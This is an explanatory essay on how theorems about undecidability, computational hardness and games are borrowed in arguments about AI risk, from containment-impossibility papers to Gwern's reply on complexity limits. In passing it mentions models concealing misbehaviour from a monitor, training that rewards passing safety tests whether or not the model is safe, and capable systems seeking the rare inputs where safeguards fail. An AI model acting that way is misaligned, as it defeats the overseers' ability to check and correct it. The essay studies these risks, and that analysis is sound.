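# How much weight informal arguments borrowed from mathematics should get in AI risk reasoning

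## What it means to borrow an argument from mathematics

People who reason about the risks of artificial intelligence often appeal to theorems. A *borrowed argument* uses a formal result to support a claim about the world that the result does not itself prove. One familiar argument is that nobody will be able to show that an advanced AI system is safe, because it has been proven that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will ever stop running. Other arguments use results about computational difficulty, rational choice or games to support claims about what AI systems will be able to do, what they will want, or how governments will compete to build them. The theorems are not in dispute, but they concern abstract machines, ideal agents and simplified games, while the conclusions concern neural networks, companies and states.

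Many of the claims at issue concern *alignment*, which means that an AI system pursues what its developers or users intend. A system can be highly capable and still misaligned, and this combination worries people most.

### The four parts

A borrowed argument consists of a theorem with its conditions, one or more bridge assumptions, a heuristic extension and a forecast.

A theorem states that if certain conditions hold, a certain conclusion follows. A *bridge assumption* links the theorem's mathematical objects to a real system. One example is "a trained model is an optimal policy." A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects at least as much reward as any other. No proof can establish a claim like this, because it is about what training actually produces.

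Often the bridge assumption is false, but the arguer expects the theorem's conclusion to hold roughly anyway. That step is the *heuristic extension*. It works for some theorems and fails for others, and a theorem's wording doesn't show which will happen. The angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees only on a flat surface, but for a triangle painted on a football pitch, the Earth's curvature changes the sum by less than a millionth of a degree. In contrast, a small change can completely reverse the conclusion of a theorem about chessboards. If two opposite corners are removed, dominoes can't cover the remaining 62 squares, because the two corners have the same colour and every domino covers one square of each colour. If one of the holes is moved to a neighbouring square, a covering always exists.

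The *forecast* is the argument's final claim about the world, such as "no one will ever solve this" or "systems of this kind will resist being switched off".

The post *analogy bank for ai safety*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the general form of an argument by analogy: B leads to C, A is sufficiently similar to B in the relevant ways, and therefore A leads to C. Its example is that AI may do more harm than good, like cigarettes, so governments should regulate it as they regulate cigarettes. An argument borrowed from mathematics has the same form, but its first premise is a theorem. Proving the theorem does not make the claim of similarity certain, and nearly all the doubt is about that claim. Unlike the cigarette comparison, though, a theorem has explicit conditions, so a critic can check whether the real system satisfies each one.

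### Terms from computing, choice and games

A yes-or-no question is *decidable* if one program can answer it correctly for every input, and *undecidable* if no program can. Whether an arbitrary program will eventually halt is undecidable, but the answer is still easy to find for many particular programs. For example, a program that only prints a word will halt.

An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. For *n* = 100, *n*³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. The class *P* contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. *NP* contains those for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not it can find one. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* illustrates the difference with a jigsaw puzzle,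 which may take a long search to assemble but can be checked at a glance once finished.

Every problem in P is also in NP. Most researchers believe that NP also contains problems outside P, but nobody has proved it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes this conjecture as often regarded as the most fundamental in the field. A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. If the conjecture is true, no polynomial-time method solves an NP-hard problem correctly on all inputs.

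The phrase "on all inputs" makes this a statement about the *worst case*, the hardest possible input, rather than the *typical case*, the inputs that arise in practice. Theorists prefer the worst case because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory* point out, it is often the more reliable measure of difficulty unless one makes fairly specific assumptions. An average requires choosing which inputs to average over, and the distribution of real inputs is seldom known.

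Two more terms come from economics. The *expected utility* of an action is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times a number representing how much the agent values it. An even chance of an outcome worth 10 or one worth 0 has an expected utility of 5, so an agent that maximises expected utility prefers it to a guaranteed outcome worth 4. An *equilibrium* of a game is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player would gain by changing only their own. Everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the right. The definition doesn't determine which one a country will reach, or whether it will reach either.

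### The travelling salesman

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip that visits every city on a list once, given the distance between each pair. The problem is NP-hard, and Hougardy and Zhong (2018) note in *Hard to Solve Instances of the Euclidean Traveling Salesman Problem* that it remains so when the cities are points on a flat map with straight-line distances.

A popular argument borrowed from mathematics concludes that even small instances of computationally hard problems are out of reach. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* quotes a typical version from the *Washington Post*, in which a laptop would need 1,000 years to find the most efficient route between 22 cities. That figure makes sense only if the laptop tries every route in turn. There are about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ round trips through 22 cities, so checking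 800 million a second would take about a millennium. In 1962 Richard Bellman, and separately Michael Held and Richard Karp, published a faster method that builds long routes out of the best short ones. It takes roughly *n*²2ⁿ steps for *n* cities, which is still exponential, but for 22 cities that is only about two billion steps. A laptop can finish them in seconds or minutes, however the cities are arranged.

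According to the University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour*, the Concorde program solved a larger instance of the traveling salesman problem in 2005 and 2006. Its 85,900 points came from a chip-design application at Bell Laboratories. In *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities*, Applegate, Bixby and colleagues (2009) then published a computer-checkable proof that the tour is optimal.

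The method first solves an easier problem, in which the salesman may use fractions of roads, subject to simple rules such as that the fractions at each city add up to two. Linear programming, a fast technique, solves this relaxed problem exactly. Since every real tour also obeys the rules, the relaxed optimum can't be longer than the best tour, so it is a lower bound. The program then raises the bound by adding inequalities that all real tours satisfy and some fractional solutions violate. With 18,312 inequalities the bound reached 142,381,678.2, less than a thousandth of one per cent below the length of a known tour, 142,382,641. This bound was tight enough for Applegate and colleagues to discard all but 265,259 of the 3.7 billion possible links between points. They closed the remaining gap by splitting the problem into cases. The original computation took over 136 years of processor time,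 and checking the proof took about 569 hours.

In 2025 the Waterloo group and a colleague at Roskilde University solved the South Korean instance, for which the number of possible tours is roughly a 2 followed by 367,308 zeros.

None of this contradicts the theorem, because very hard instances exist and researchers have built them. Hougardy and Zhong placed about 200 points along the sides of a triangle and along the lines from its corners to its centre. Concorde needed several days to solve the instance, over a million times as long as for a standard benchmark instance of similar size. Zhong (2021), in *Lower Bounds on the Integraliy Ratio of the Subtour LP*, constructed a 52-point instance that took the solver more than two days. Vercesi and Buchanan (2026), in *TSP instances that require exponentially many subtour elimination constraints*, constructed instances that defeat one of the method's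 main tools, the inequalities that stop a route from splitting into separate loops. On their hardest family, the number of these inequalities needed grows at least in proportion to 1.618ⁿ. These results concern one method, and another algorithm might do better on the same points, but they show that the number of cities is a poor guide to difficulty.

In the four-part scheme, the theorem was sound, and the forecast failed because of the bridge assumption that the instances people want to solve resemble the worst ones. People often also assume that only a perfect answer will do, but a delivery company that accepts a route one per cent too long faces a different problem from the one in the theorem. Hougardy and Zhong point out that for points on a flat map, polynomial-time methods can get as close to the shortest tour as anyone likes, whereas for a broader class of distances no such method can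 guarantee a tour within a factor of 123/122 of the optimum unless P equals NP.

The hardness result was still informative. Nobody has found a method that is fast on every instance, and 136 processor-years is a lot of computing. "NP-hard" meant that nobody could promise success in advance from the problem's size alone, though success was still possible.

### Applying, extending and speaking in metaphor

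People can use the same sentence about a theorem in different ways. Suppose a hospital manager says that drawing up the nurses' rota is NP-hard. She may mean that no known algorithm is fast on every conceivable rota, which is a correct *application* of a theorem if the general problem is of the right type. She may mean that next month's rota will therefore be late, which is an *extension* from all rotas to this one. Or she may only mean that the job is difficult, in which case she is using the term as a *metaphor* and not relying on a theorem.

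Applying a theorem takes work. The proof of the 85,900-point tour uses a theorem that turns any solution to a companion problem, the dual, into a lower bound on the length of every tour, provided the solution satisfies all the dual's constraints. Ordinary software rounds its numbers, so its solutions often violate those constraints slightly, and then the theorem guarantees nothing. Applegate and colleagues therefore adjusted each solution until every constraint held, which weakened the bound marginally, and did the sums in a number format that adds without rounding. Bridge assumptions still remain, since the proof relies on 6,646 lines of checking code being correct, and the tour of South Korean bars is the shortest only according to a mapping program's estimates of walking time.

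Extension skips some of this work, openly or not. It is a legitimate way to form an expectation, but the support it gives depends on how the conclusion changes when the conditions fail, which needs a separate argument. A metaphor can prompt a useful question but gives no support. A quick way to detect a metaphor is to check whether the argument specifies what the input is, how its size is measured and what would count as a correct answer.

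### Lost quantifiers

Many slips between theorem and forecast come from dropping a few small words, which logicians call quantifiers.

An undecidability theorem proves that for every program there is an input on which it fails. In conversation this easily becomes "there is an input on which every program fails", which is false. The right answer for any one input is yes or no, so either a program that always answers yes or one that always answers no gets it right. The theorem rules out a single method that works for all inputs, but it doesn't show that any particular input is unsolvable.

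People also drop the qualifier "there is an input" when they borrow hardness results. A worst-case theorem guarantees that at least one bad input exists at each of infinitely many sizes, but it doesn't establish how common such inputs are.

A statement about what happens "in the limit" is about inputs that grow without bound. In autumn 2026, for example, an unreleased OpenAI model found a way to multiply two *n*-digit numbers in fewer than the classic *n* log *n* steps (*OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026, a list on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website). Big O Speedrun, a site that tracks such records, gives the new bound as *n* times log *n* raised to the power 1 − 1.6 × 10⁻⁵⁵. This is a real advance in theory. But leaving constant factors aside, the new bound is half the old one only when the logarithm of *n* is itself a number with more than 10⁵⁴ digits, and no computer will ever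 hold an input that large.

The phrase "on average over goals" comes from theorems in which every goal an agent might have is given a weight, and most of those goals are shown to share some feature. A real system gets its goals from training, which does not pick them at random from all possible goals. The "no free lunch" theorems have a similar structure, showing that no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. The blog essay *counting arguments and ai* points out that this style of reasoning would seem to rule out phone autocorrect, which works better than chance because it only has to handle the words people actually type.

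### Why the AI debate leans on theorems

The AI systems that cause the most concern do not exist yet. Nobody can run experiments on a machine that outperforms all human experts and has escaped its developers' control, so there is little direct evidence, and people turn to arguments that seem to apply to any system.

There is a serious case for borrowing arguments from mathematics. Engineers made cars and aircraft safe largely by building them, watching them fail and correcting the faults. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that this will not work for a superintelligent AI, because developers can test their ideas only while the system is too weak to do lasting harm, and those ideas must then work on the first try once it is strong enough to kill everyone. If they are right, developers need knowledge that extends beyond the cases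 anyone has tried. A theorem can provide it because it applies to everything that meets its conditions, including systems far larger than any that exist. The essay *Failure might imply existential catastrophe* makes this case for theorems and similar formal arguments, and suggests that perhaps nothing less rigorous would do. It adds that the theorem's preconditions must describe real systems well, which it calls "a non trivial assumption".

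*Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* (Barnett 2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects ten comparisons from prominent speakers, who likened advanced AI to an alien species, an engineered virus and nuclear weapons, among other things. Barnett objected that audiences mistake such comparisons for arguments and wrongly come to believe that they rest on a specific, credible model of AI. He also thought that speakers choose them selectively. For example, the researcher Ajeya Cotra had compared training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when small but can seriously injure its keeper as an adult. Barnett asked why she chose a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever. He thought the comparison showed that misalignment is logically possible but gave no evidence that it is likely. He made an exception for analogies used as examples from a reference class,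 provided the arguer first searches for all the relevant examples and not only the convenient ones.

Barnett's complaint about comparisons to animals and aliens also applies to heuristic extensions of theorems. Such an extension also claims that two cases are alike, and the theorem it starts from strengthens the impression that there is a worked-out model behind it.

Replies came within days. Chris Leong argued that most people need something concrete, and proposed that writers pair each analogy with a rival one and explain where between the two they think AI lies. He defended the chimpanzee analogy as a warning that good treatment may not be enough to produce good character. Another commenter, RobertM, valued analogies as compressed messages that help people quickly find where their models differ. Barnett had called his own expectation, that humans will shape AI systems and absorb them into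 society, a "straightforward extrapolation" of current trends. David Manheim replied that this was also informal reasoning without an explicit model, and that an analogy at least lets everyone see what the argument is. That objection seems fair, because someone who gives up analogies and borrowed theorems still has to extrapolate, and extrapolation also relies on bridge assumptions.

Barnett renewed the complaint with two co-authors in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), published on the blog of their AI company, Mechanize, whose business gives them a stake in the answer. They concede that it would be unreasonable to demand direct evidence of a hostile superintelligence before one exists. But they ask that a theory about such systems also make testable predictions about earlier and weaker ones, and they say that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory makes none. They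 also reject the premise of a single attempt, because they expect AI systems to pass through a long middle range in which the systems can resist control only in some circumstances and developers can still observe and fix problems. Manheim had made much the same demand for predictions the year before, when he found no concrete ones in Barnett's picture of the future. Each side wants the other to make an *advance prediction*, which is a forecast stated before the outcome is known and specific enough that it could turn out wrong.

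## Undecidability as an argument that AI cannot be shown to be safe

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that the halting problem, the question of whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, is undecidable. Henry Rice extended the result in 1953 to almost every question about what programs do. People who doubt that anyone can show an advanced AI system to be safe have based arguments on both theorems, and several new versions appeared in 2025 and 2026.

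### The two theorems

Turing's proof works by contradiction. Suppose a program called HALTS could read the description of any program and always answer correctly whether that program stops. Someone could then write a second program, CONTRARY, which runs HALTS on CONTRARY's own description and does the opposite of the answer. If HALTS answers "stops", CONTRARY loops forever, and if HALTS answers "runs forever", CONTRARY stops. Either answer is wrong, so HALTS cannot exist. Running a program and watching it doesn't solve the problem, because a program that is still going after a million steps may stop at step 1,000,001, as David Evans (2017) explains in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*.

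Rice's theorem implies that no program can decide, for every program, whether it has a given behavioural property, such as never outputting a password. A behavioural property depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and the theorem applies if some programs have the property and others lack it. It does not cover properties of a program's text, which can be easy to check, such as whether the program is longer than 100 lines.

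### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) made the application to AI that drew the most press coverage, in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They suppose that a function Harm(R, D) can decide whether running program R on input D would harm people. Then they take an arbitrary program T with an input I and build a new program, HaltHarm, which runs T on I and then runs a routine that harms people. T runs in isolation and can't hurt anyone, so HaltHarm is harmful exactly when T halts on I. Anyone who had Harm could therefore use it to solve the halting problem, which no program can solve, so no such function exists.

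This proof correctly shows that no procedure that always finishes can sort all programs into harmful and harmless ones without making a mistake. The paper's title, however, is about superintelligent machines. To apply the proof to them, Alfonseca and colleagues explicitly assume that such a machine must be able to simulate every possible program, that its input is the state of the world, and that its language contains at least one operation that harms people. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the problem of containing it.

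That assumption is too weak to support the conclusion. A machine's harmfulness does not become undecidable just because the machine can run every program. The proof itself contains a counterexample, T, which may be as powerful as any computer but is certain to be harmless because it is isolated. HaltHarm is hard to judge because whether it does harm depends on the outcome of an arbitrary computation. To apply the theorem to a real AI system, someone would have to show that the system has that structure.

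The definition of containment also requires the controller to stop the machine whenever it would do harm and to let it run otherwise. The theorem does not rule out a controller that blocks every harmful action and some harmless ones. A controller that blocks everything would be safe but useless, and less restrictive controllers involve a trade-off between safety and usefulness. Undecidability does not determine how much usefulness must be given up for a given gain in safety.

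Alfonseca and colleagues concede that a checker might, at best, have an arbitrarily small but nonzero error rate. They also note that people use their phones every day even though nobody can prove that opening an app won't set off a chain of events ending in nuclear war. They doubt that such practical confidence would carry over to a superintelligence, but add that computability theory cannot settle the matter. Engineers formally verify some software, such as train scheduling systems. Alfonseca and colleagues think formal verification will not help with a superintelligence, because it would be written in a general-purpose programming language and take in the whole state of the world. But engineers also write simple, checkable programs in general-purpose languages, so the choice of language cannot be the obstacle.

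Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate how hard the problem is by comparing it with the search for "busy beavers", the simple machines that write the most symbols before stopping. The busy beaver problem is undecidable in general, and when they wrote, about 40 machines with five internal states remained unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all the five-state cases with a computer-checked proof. This did not contradict the theorem because, as Alfonseca and colleagues explain, undecidability means that the method must grow more complex without limit as the number of states rises, but any given number of states may still be manageable.

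### The reply from Cambridge

Many press reports presented the paper as a proof that safe AI is impossible, so the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge published a reply within weeks. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) says the error is to treat a result about arbitrary programs as if it applied to each particular program. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Similarly, researchers have formally verified software as complex as an operating system, although no procedure can check every program.

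CSER also addressed the assumption that a superintelligence could run any program. Developers could build an AI system that does not execute arbitrary subroutines, and a capable system would in any case choose routines likely to finish and help with its task. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but nobody concludes from this that human behaviour is unpredictable in principle.

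The reply is right about the logic but less reassuring about practice. It grants that AI programs can be complex and have unintended consequences, which it calls "a great potential source of risk". It also says that writing a program that is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. That applies to software people write by hand, but developers do not write a neural network's behaviour line by line, and many AI agents now write and run their own code. Developers could still forbid arbitrary subroutines, but these agents would lose much of their usefulness.

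### What finite memory changes

Turing's theorem assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A machine with *n* bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ possible configurations. If it receives no new input and returns to an earlier configuration, it will repeat the same loop forever. As Evans notes, this makes the halting problem decidable for real computers, because a machine still running after as many steps as it has configurations will never stop.

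Checking every possible configuration is hopeless in practice. Even 300 bits, enough to store about 37 letters, allow some 2 × 10⁹⁰ configurations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For a real system, then, the obstacle is the time a check would take, not undecidability. Turing's proof gives no estimate of that time, and a clever method might need far fewer steps than checking every configuration.

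The halting problem doesn't arise for many neural networks, because one pass through such a network is a fixed sequence of additions, multiplications and similar operations, so it always stops. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that if the input has *L* bits, one could in principle check all 2ᴸ inputs. The problem returns when the network runs in a loop. A language model produces text piece by piece until it generates an end marker, and nothing guarantees that it ever will, so developers cap the length. Agent software calls the model repeatedly inside an outer loop, which may have no cap.

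Melo and colleagues propose building systems that are certain to halt. A counter could force the system into a final state, or its objective could include a penalty that grows as it runs and eventually exceeds any possible reward. A separate "judge" program would examine each output and replace any it rejects with a harmless default. Melo and colleagues admit that halting makes a system decidable but not aligned, and that writing the judge is the main practical difficulty.

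A step limit is sensible and easy to impose, but it achieves less than the paper's title suggests. The remaining check may still have to cover 2ᴸ inputs. A rising penalty will stop only an agent that maximises reward minus that penalty, and it is uncertain whether a trained system pursues its stated objective. The limit also stops the machine but not its effects, since an agent can send an email or start a program elsewhere and then halt on schedule.

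### Self-modification and unprovable truths

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that restricting the question to finite, halting machines does not avoid undecidability. He relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem, which implies that no program can decide, for every statement in a standard logical language, whether it holds in all finite structures. Even if each finite machine could be checked, no general method could certify a property across all of them. Someone deploying an AI system doesn't normally need such a method, because they have one system on known hardware. Gumbau Mezquita answers that a system able to rewrite itself could turn into any other finite machine.

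He therefore proves a theorem about self-modification. Suppose a rule turns each program into its successor and makes at least one safe program unsafe. Under some technical conditions, no algorithm can decide, for every starting program, whether the next modification will change its safety status. This is Rice's theorem again, applied to the property of keeping the same safety status after a modification. He infers that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can receive a lasting certificate of safety.

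This inference again mistakes a result about all programs for a result about one. A program that rewrites itself every night to print the new date never stops changing, yet anyone can see that it will stay harmless. Gumbau Mezquita himself grants that a single fixed, finite system is decidable, though the check may be infeasible, and that whether a deployed system's changes ever make it unsafe is an empirical question. It is still fair to warn that a safety certificate for one version of a system does not automatically cover later versions.

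Another version of the argument borrows from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology concludes that every set of guardrails will let through some "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden information.

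His proof, which adapts an argument by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, instead concerns an unprovable truth of the form "every program that outputs the prompt *x* is longer than *n*". A search program could go through forbidden prompts and possible proofs until it found a proof of such a statement, and then print the prompt. It would only need to store the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits, plus a fixed amount of code. For large *n*, it would therefore be much shorter than *n*, but it would have printed a prompt that had been proved to require a program longer than *n*. This is a contradiction, so no such proof exists for large *n*.

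This is a limit on proving that a prompt cannot be compressed, whereas a guardrail has to recognise forbidden prompts. The search program in the proof runs through the list of forbidden prompts, so it needs a way to identify them. If a guardrail blocks every prompt, the theorem still holds, but no jailbreak can succeed. The experiments Vassilev cites, in which attackers got past the defences of AI agents nearly every time, support his forecast better than the theorem does. His advice to keep searching for new attacks and updating the rules is sound whether or not the argument from Gödel works.

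### From undecidable to hard

Some recent arguments rely instead on computational difficulty, which suits finite systems better. In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) proves that checking whether an AI system is safe on every input is coNP-complete. For problems in coNP, a short piece of evidence can establish the answer "no". Here, that evidence is a single input on which the system behaves unsafely. The proof converts any logical formula into a system that is safe on every input if and only if the formula is true under every assignment of true and false to its variables. A fast safety checker would therefore also give a fast way to test whether a formula is always true, and most researchers believe no such method exists.

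Yao extends the result to systems that may make occasional errors, but only if the permitted error rate is smaller than the lowest non-zero rate the system could have, which amounts to permitting no errors. He nevertheless claims that a realistic requirement, one failure in a billion, falls in the intractable region for any sufficiently complex system. But the threshold falls as systems become more complex. If the input has 100 bits and all inputs count equally, the lowest non-zero error rate is about 10⁻³⁰, far below one in a billion. Five billion random tests would have a more than 99 per cent chance of revealing an error rate of one in a billion. The main difficulty is that testers can seldom sample from the conditions a system will meet in use, and the theorem does not address this.

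Yao concludes that perfect safety through machine learning is "logically impossible", based on his theorems and an informal argument that nobody can list all the rules a safe system must follow. A hardness theorem cannot support that conclusion, because it concerns the time needed to check arbitrary systems, and some systems are both safe and easy to check.

Yao gives a serious reason for caring about the worst case. A capable system with the wrong goals would look for the rare situations in which its safeguards fail, so good average behaviour would not be enough. This justifies requiring safety on every input. But the hardness result is about a different worst case, the hardest system a verifier might be given, and developers choose which systems they build. The two cases would be connected if training, or the AI itself, tended to produce systems that are unusually hard to check. That may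 happen, but it would need separate evidence.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Gerrit Großmann, 2026) collects results of the same kind. One is that verifying even simple properties of a neural network is NP-complete when the network is built from a common type of artificial neuron, which outputs zero if its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on unchanged. For any fixed pattern of neurons switched on and off, the network is a simple linear formula, but *k* neurons allow up to 2ᵏ patterns. For an idealised version of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, verification belongs to a class of problems that theorists believe is far harder. Other researchers have proved limits on filtering a model's inputs and outputs.

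Großmann says that these are worst-case results and do not make every restricted system or property hard to verify. He defends their use by arguing that a general guarantee has to hold in difficult cases too, and adds that even a tiny failure rate produces many failures when people use a system millions of times. He objects to the rival proposal of "guaranteed safe AI", which combines a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier, because its guarantee is only as good as the world model.

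His careful conclusion is that nobody should expect a general procedure to certify alignment in open-ended conditions, and this stays close to the theorems. The heading above it, "Alignment is not solvable", goes much further. He supports the stronger claim mostly with experiments, such as those in which models conceal misbehaviour after developers train them against a monitor. Those experiments would be just as worrying if verification were easy in theory.

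### Termination provers

Computer scientists have previously gone from "no method works for all programs" to "we will not manage it for the programs we care about". For decades, many programmers took Turing's theorem to mean that automatic tools could not usefully prove that software terminates, and saying that a task was "like the halting problem" could end a discussion. Around 2005, researchers began to build tools that usefully proved termination. They changed the question slightly by letting the tools answer "unknown" as well as "yes" or "no". A tool could trivially meet this new requirement by always answering "unknown", so the difficulty is making that answer rare.

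The basic technique comes from Turing, who published it thirteen years after his impossibility proof. Suppose a program starts with two whole numbers, *x* and *y*, and repeats a loop as long as both are greater than zero. On each pass, the user chooses either to lower *x* by 1 and raise *y* by 1, or to lower *y* by 1. The loop must end whatever the user chooses, though this isn't obvious because *y* can rise. The proof uses the quantity 2*x* + *y*. The first choice changes it by −2 + 1 = −1, and the second also changes it by −1. Since it falls by 1 on every pass and stays positive while the loop runs, the loop has to stop. Programmers call such a quantity a *ranking function*.

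Checking a ranking function is usually easy, but finding one can be hard. If the first choice let the user set *y* to any number, for example, no whole-number ranking function would exist, because *y* could jump arbitrarily high. Newer tools handle this case by combining several simple measures. Here, between any two moments in the run, either *x* or *y* has fallen. The tool must verify this over any number of passes, not just one. If the second choice also raised *x* by 1, some quantity would still fall on every pass, but two passes could return both numbers to their starting values, and the loop could go on forever.

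Using these methods, a Microsoft tool called Terminator proved termination for some Windows device drivers and found subtle errors in others. The theorem guarantees that no such tool can handle every program, but Terminator handled many important ones, mainly because programmers almost never write loops whose termination depends on deep mathematics.

This record is strong evidence that undecidable problems are not hopeless. It is weaker evidence that people will verify advanced AI, because programmers design loops they can understand, whereas training selects a network for its results. Safety also lacks the exact definition that termination has.

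### Virus scanners

Fred Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that no program can tell without error, from a program's code, whether it is a virus. His construction resembles Turing's. A program runs the detector on itself and infects other programs only if the detector reports that it is not a virus. Evans reaches the same result with a program that first runs another program and then infects a file. Alfonseca and colleagues used the same construction in their argument about harm.

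Cohen noted that a suitable scheme can detect any particular virus. For example, if a virus marks infected files with 1234567 in the first line, a scanner can look for that line, but an attacker who knows about the scanner can change the mark to 123456. He suggested that viruses and defences might coexist and evolve, each effective against only part of the other side, and that users might have to accept false alarms and some missed viruses in order to catch most viruses. A later version, Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, made a stronger claim, "the infeasibility of viral defense in large classes of systems".

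The informal forecast of 1984 has held up well. Security companies still miss new viruses and raise false alarms, and attackers still alter their programs to evade detection. Selcuk, Orhan and Batur report, in a review of undecidable problems in malware analysis, that the number of malicious programs these companies encounter multiplies every year. Imperfect detection has nevertheless been good enough for most people to keep using computers.

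Termination and virus detection are both undecidable, by nearly the same proof, so undecidability cannot explain why the forecast of failure was wrong for termination and right for virus detection. The presence of an opponent explains the difference better. Hardly anyone writes a device driver to defeat a termination prover, but virus writers test their work against scanners and change it until it passes. Cohen's example of the altered first line would work just as well if perfect detection were possible in theory but too slow in practice.

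Both situations arise in efforts to show that AI systems are safe. A developer who restricts a component so that a verifier can handle it works under the conditions in which termination provers succeeded. Like the makers of virus scanners, a company that defends a chatbot against jailbreaks faces people who adapt. A developer might face a similar problem if the training process rewards a model for passing safety tests, whether or not the model is safe. In those cases it is reasonable to expect that detection will always be imperfect, and the evidence for this comes from how attackers and training processes behave.

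## Computational hardness as a limit on what AI can do

Unlike undecidability, computational hardness usually appears in arguments that AI is less dangerous than people fear. Many important problems are NP-hard, so on this view even a vastly more intelligent machine could solve only slightly larger problems than people can, and would gain little power from its extra intelligence.

### Reasons to expect a cap

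In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, an essay on the website of the investment firm Pebblebed, Adams (2026) argues that nobody can prove theorems about "intelligence" because, unlike hardness, it has no technical definition. He argues that hard problems surround any superintelligence just as they surround people, and that being smarter does not help. He also suggests using hard problems to build barriers around AI, as cryptographers use them to protect messages. He thinks fears about superintelligence are too vague to justify extreme measures such as banning research.

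The technologist Nathan Myhrvold wrote that some mathematical problems will always be challenging or impossible for computers, so people who can push forward the boundary of hard problems "need never fear for lack of work".

The writer Ramez Naam made a more quantitative argument about machines that design their own successors. He assumed that designing a mind of intelligence *N* takes effort proportional to *N*². An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then supply twice the team's effort, enough to design a mind √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team. That successor would be only about 70 per cent as intelligent as the AI that designed it, so self-improvement would stall. Naam thought the difficulty might even grow exponentially, and gave the travelling salesman problem and some cases of protein folding as examples of such problems. He also pointed out that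 chemists can buy trillions of times more computing power per dollar than in the 1950s and still find molecules hard to model.

### Gwern's reply

The best-known reply is *Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern. He reconstructs the argument as claiming that most tasks that matter to an intelligent agent belong to hard complexity classes, and that agents can solve such tasks only at small sizes. The best agent therefore solves only slightly larger instances than its rivals, earns slightly greater rewards and ends up only slightly better off in the long run. Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows, but he considers every premise doubtful or false.

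An agent can get around a problem's worst case in several ways. It can use a method that is fast on typical inputs or specialised for the inputs it actually receives. It can accept a small chance of error or a nearly optimal answer. By 2007, for example, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was provably within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible length. An agent can also change the problem. A warehouse robot that navigates worse than a person can still do the job if its owner puts barcodes on the floor.

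Complexity classes also ignore constant factors. One agent can run a million times faster than another that faces the same growth in difficulty, because it has better code, specialised chips or more machines. How much this helps depends on how quickly the work grows with the input size, *n*. If the work grows as *n*², the faster agent can handle inputs 1,000 times larger in the same time. If it grows as 2ⁿ and no shortcut exists, the same speedup adds only about 20 to *n*. Gwern's point about constant factors is therefore strong for moderately hard problems but weak for exponential ones, where his argument depends on avoiding the worst case.

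Naam's calculation also holds computing power fixed. Gwern notes that an AI could create another system as intelligent as itself at almost no cost by copying itself, and it could also buy or build more hardware. Progress has been substantial despite diminishing returns. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in training computation cut a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, by only about a tenth. Developers still spent far more on computing, and they found better methods. As of late 2026, the best AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

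The last part of Gwern's reply is that a small advantage can decide a contest. He compares the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's peak rating, about 2882, with a leading 2016 program's rating of 3358. The standard formula gives the program an expected score of 0.94 per game. If that is treated as its chance of winning each game, it would win about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. Small advantages can also accumulate. For example, an investor who earns one percentage point more than others each year eventually becomes much richer than them. An AI could also change the world without solving larger problems than people do, because its owners could run millions of copies.

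Chess and Go also undermine Myhrvold's argument. On boards of arbitrary size, finding the best move in Go is at least as hard as any problem in NP, yet programs beat every human player without playing perfectly. In mathematics, too, searching for a formal proof of limited length is NP-complete in general, but AI has now solved some of the most famous open problems. In *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, June 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow called one such result impressive. AI had settled Paul Erdős's question about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Fortnow still does not expect any human or machine to resolve P versus NP in his lifetime.

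Gwern's reply refutes the claim that hardness must keep AI's influence small, but it doesn't show that the influence will be large. Someone could accept every step and still expect AI to run short of data, money or useful experiments. Gwern also goes a little too far when he concludes that complexity classes offer little guidance about what agents can do. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Complexity no bar to AI* answered that complexity is a decent rule of thumb, since sorting a list is easy and simulating quantum mechanics is hard. The commenter added that the rule works best when it refers to the average difficulty of finding an approximate answer, not the worst-case difficulty of finding an exact one. That seems right, and three famous hardness results show how much the distinction matters.

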